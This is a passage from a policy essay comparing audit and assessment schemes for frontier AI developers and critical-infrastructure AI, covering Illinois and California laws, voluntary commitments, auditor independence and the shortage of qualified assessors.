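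According to DLA Piper (2026), the audit tests only compliance with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they manage catastrophic risks. Each developer writes its own framework, and a less demanding framework is easier to comply with. The auditor must explain any deviation. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's attorney general. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $3 million is at most 0.6% of annual revenue.

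Illinois has good rules on access and publication, but it still lets developers choose and pay their auditors. That arrangement failed in Gujarat, even though auditors there also had to meet competence standards and could lose their certification. Levi and colleagues note that a state agency can already charge the large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. Legislators might fix the problem by letting the agency collect the auditors' pay in the same way and assign the auditors itself.

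California passed two laws on assessors, both signed on September 9, 2026. As enacted, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for recognising expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". Nobody has to hire one. The company under assessment may pay the organisation at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. An earlier version, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission to write standards for the audits, but the final law has no such commission.

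The other law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), makes registration compulsory after January 1, 2029 for anyone selling audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors can't assess their own work or assign someone to audit an area that person was responsible for at the same company in the previous 12 months. Earlier drafts also barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final text only forbids them to seek or accept a job at the company during the audit, so an auditor could start work there a week after the audit ends. To register, auditors describe their own methods and qualifications. The state publishes these descriptions without testing the auditors' skill or endorsing anyone.

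The voluntary schemes give outsiders even less power. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, and the agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluators in November partly fulfil that promise.

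| Scheme | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Access | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's new rules | Chance | A central fund | Visits, with a fifth of readings repeated | The regulator can fine or close the plant |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary | A redacted report becomes public, and the attorney general can sue |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an assessment | The company | As agreed | No automatic consequence |
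| California AB 1405 | The company | The company | As agreed, but the report must list any gaps | The report goes to the company |
| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | No legal right | No legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | No outside rule | As agreed | OpenAI can't suppress a finding merely for being unfavourable, but needn't act on it |

As of early December 2026, none of the three state laws had produced an audit. Illinois's law and SB 813 take effect on January 1, 2027, but the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, so the timetable may not hold.

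Embedding evaluators could still prove the most useful of these arrangements, because someone who sees the work every day is harder to mislead than someone who reads a report once a year. But embedded evaluators are also the easiest to get rid of, because even those who take no money from a developer need its permission to see the next model, and may soften their criticism to keep that access. A legal right of access would help them more than a rule about fees.

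None of these schemes requires a waterworks or hospital to have its AI assessed, but a utility could make an assessment by one of California's recognised organisations a condition of purchase. It would be better still for the utility to choose the organisation and recover the cost through the contract, because it bears the consequences if the assessment is wrong.

### Too few people who can do the work

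Choosing assessors at random works only if there are enough good ones to choose from. Most of the people best able to examine a frontier model work, or used to work, for the companies that build such models. Strict rules on former employees protect independence but shrink an already small pool of assessors. One compromise is to let people who recently left these companies advise an audit team but not decide the result.

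The law can demand more assessment than assessors can supply, as happened with medical devices in Europe. Stricter EU rules began to apply in 2021. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications, but the assessors, known as notified bodies, had issued only 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission's proposal to postpone the deadlines. The EU then extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device. The same bodies will now also have to assess the AI in these devices.

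There are few frontier developers, so a handful of expert teams could audit them all, but critical infrastructure is harder to cover. Suppose a tenth of America's roughly 50,000 community water systems installed an AI controller, and two assessors spent ten days at each one every year. The visits would take 100,000 working days, or about 450 people working full time. Each assessor would have to understand both water treatment and machine learning, and few people do. Fewer people would need both skills if a standard controller were examined centrally and local inspectors checked only the meters, data and staff.

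Certifying a barrier instead of the AI leaves the conflict of interest in place. The maker of a dosing limiter chooses and pays the firm that certifies it, and the laboratories that evaluate security chips under the Common Criteria work for the chips' manufacturers. The TÜV Rheinland group itself certifies industrial safety equipment.

But a lenient certificate for a barrier is much easier to expose. A regulator could buy a limiter on the open market and have a second laboratory send it a thousand requests for excessive doses. If the limiter lets one through, there is little room to argue that the first laboratory did its job. Rechecking a chest-scan tool takes hundreds of confirmed cases, and a second review of a frontier developer's risk management may only produce a disagreement between experts.
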